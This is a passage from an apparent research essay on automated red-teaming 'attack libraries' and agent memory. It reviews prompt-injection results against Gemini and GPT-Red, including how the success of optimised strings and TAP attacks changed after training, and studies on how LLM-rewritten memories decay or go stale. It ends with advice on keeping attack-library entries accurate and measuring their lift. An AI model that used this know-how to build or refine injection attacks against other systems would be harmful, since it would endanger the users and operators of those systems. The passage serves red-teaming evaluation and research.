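Suppose a library contains four groups of entries, each with a success rate of 60%, and the developer trains the model only on examples from the first group. Afterwards the success rates are 5%, 15%, 55% and 58%. The first two groups probably exploit the same flaw, while the others seem to exploit something else. If all four rates had fallen to 10%, the groups might all share one flaw, or the model might just have become more cautious.

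The GPT-Red results fit the idea of a common cause, because training on one set of attacks improved resistance to stronger attacks and to attacks in a new area of work. One plausible cause, identified in *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, is that models confuse trusted instructions with untrusted data. A model that learned to give less authority to outside text would resist many injections, however they were worded. But Wallace and colleagues did not train on one class of attack and test on the others separately, so their results do not show which classes share the cause.

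The Gemini results suggest at least two causes. Google's training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool. With the calendar tool, the success rate of random strings fell from 98.6% to zero, while TAP's fell only from 100% to 94.6%. The researchers had optimised new strings against Gemini 2.5, so the strings' age does not explain the failure. The new model had apparently lost a weakness that the strings relied on but TAP did not. The researchers also suspect that Gemini 2.5's greater ability made it more susceptible to attacks in ordinary language, which would have offset some of the benefit of the training.

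These comparisons concern causes within a single model. The argument would extend to a second model only if its developer trained it on the same first group of entries and the same second group stopped working.

### When rewriting makes a memory worse

A library can also get worse while its targets stay the same. Many systems have a language model revise the stored lessons as new experience arrives, on the assumption that revision makes the lessons more general. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs*, using agents doing harmless tasks such as online shopping and science exercises.

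As the number of examples grew, the benefit usually rose at first and then disappeared. On the shopping tasks, an agent succeeded 20% of the time with no memory, 64% with lessons distilled from eight examples, and 20% with lessons from 128 examples.

In one experiment, GPT-5.4 began with 19 visual puzzles that it could solve every time without a memory. The researchers gave it the correct solutions and had it update its lessons after each puzzle. After ten rounds, it solved only 10 of the 19. When it instead wrote its lessons from all the puzzles at once, it still solved all 19, even after 50 rounds of refreshing the lessons. Both conditions used the same puzzles and solutions, so the repeated small revisions must have caused the decline.

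Zhang and colleagues repeated the test on 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved at least once in ten attempts without memory. After ten rounds of updates, the model's average success rate fell from 58.5% to 38.5%, and it could no longer solve 13 of the puzzles in ten attempts. In case-based reasoning terms, the memory had reduced the system's competence.

More capable models had the same problem. In another experiment, coding agents could inspect, revise and delete their own memories as they saw fit.

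| Model | No memory | Best result with memory | After 400 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78% | 80% | 68% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40% | 58% | 48% |
| GLM 5.2 | 22% | 44% | 22% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28% | 40% | 18% |

Only Claude Sonnet 5 still benefited from its memory at the end. Measuring the later decline from a best result picked after the fact exaggerates it, but two models finished ten points below where they started.

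Zhang and colleagues identify three ways the lessons went wrong: the models grouped experiences that did not belong together, dropped the conditions under which a lesson applied, and fitted their lessons too closely to a narrow set of examples. All three could happen in an attack library. If a summariser omits that a strategy worked only on one model's coding agent, the entry will seem to describe a general weakness. Attack libraries might decay more slowly, because many systems add new strategies without rewriting the old ones and a judge checks every attempt.

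The simplest remedy was to keep the original episodes. On several tasks, an agent that read raw records of past attempts did about as well as agents with distilled lessons. In the puzzle environment, agents that could choose between keeping, deleting and summarising episodes mostly kept them, and were twice as accurate as agents forced to summarise every time. Turning summarising off worked equally well. Raw records eventually become too long to read, so the researchers recommend summarising selectively and keeping the evidence.

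### Errors that return and records that go stale

A mistaken lesson may return after it is deleted. *More Memory, Worse Agents* (Wang, Panaganti and Zhou, 2026) describes a cycle in which a lesson influences what an agent does, the system records the result, and a model later derives the same lesson from that record. In an attack library, a false belief that flattery works on model A could lead the attacker to use flattery in every successful attack, including those that succeeded for other reasons. A model summarising the records would then conclude again that flattery works.

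Their remedy is to store only what happened. For each new task, the agent retrieves similar past attempts, writes guidance if that seems useful, and discards it afterwards. They tested this on three benchmarks with three models. The averages over the nine combinations are as follows.

| What the agent kept between tasks | Average success |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 41% |
| Lessons only | 49% |
| Records and lessons | 49% |
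| Records only | 53% |
| Records, with temporary guidance | 60% |

On average, agents did worse with both lessons and records than with records alone. Part of the 60% may come from another feature of the design, which uses past results to learn when to write guidance and what kind to write. The evidence for the cycle is also indirect, since Wang, Panaganti and Zhou found associations between earlier and later lessons that are consistent with it. Old mistakes can still survive in the records, but the agent has another chance to interpret the records correctly with each new task.

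Accurate information also causes trouble once it is out of date. Mishra and Mishra (2026), in *When Does Memory Help?*, gave agents office tasks that depended on facts from earlier sessions, such as an agreed refund. In the hardest tasks, the fact had changed and the agent needed the latest version. Agents using GPT-4.1 mini, a 2025 model, completed 35% to 70% of these tasks, depending on the type of work, with a memory that retrieved similar records. They completed 75% to 100% with a memory that replaced old facts with new ones. Combining the two methods did worse than replacement alone, because retrieval brought back the outdated facts.

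When Mishra and Mishra added outdated records to customer support tasks at a rate of 30%, the combined memory's success rate fell by 25 points. Agents also acted on the correct, current value in only 30 of the 55 cases where the retrieved records included it.

Replacing old facts is a poor solution for a library that researchers use to compare models. If an entry worked on GPT-5.5 and fails on GPT-5.6, both results are true, and the change between them is valuable evidence. In the experiments, agents that read the full history in order succeeded on at least 95% of the tasks with changed facts, so a library could keep every result with its date, model version, filters and judge, and index only the latest one.

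Keeping lessons linked to their evidence also helps. In *Don't Just Trust Your Memory*, Lee, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined 355 failures on tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts without memory. A model acting as judge traced 52% of them to a stored item that the agent had followed. Most often the item was wrong, but sometimes the agent had misused a correct item or applied it in the wrong situation. When the researchers let the agent look up the original run behind each lesson, average success rose from 87.0% to 90.2%, compared with 79.5% without memory. The share of previously solved tasks on which the agent failed fell from 6.5% to 4.5%. Some of these failures are due to chance, since the agent failed on 9.7% of previously solved tasks when it was rerun without memory.

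Lee and colleagues separate two effects that an average conceals. Gain is the share of previously failed tasks that the agent solves with its memory, and regression is the share of previously solved tasks on which it now fails. If s is the success rate without a library, the same idea gives

lift = (1 − s) × gain − s × regression

When s is 50%, a library with a gain of 20% and no regression has a lift of 10 points, as does one with a gain of 40% and a regression of 20%. The second library has more useful entries but also some that mislead the attacker. If its builders could correct those entries without losing any of the gain, its lift would double to 20 points. To estimate gain or regression reliably, they would have to run each request several times, with and without the library.
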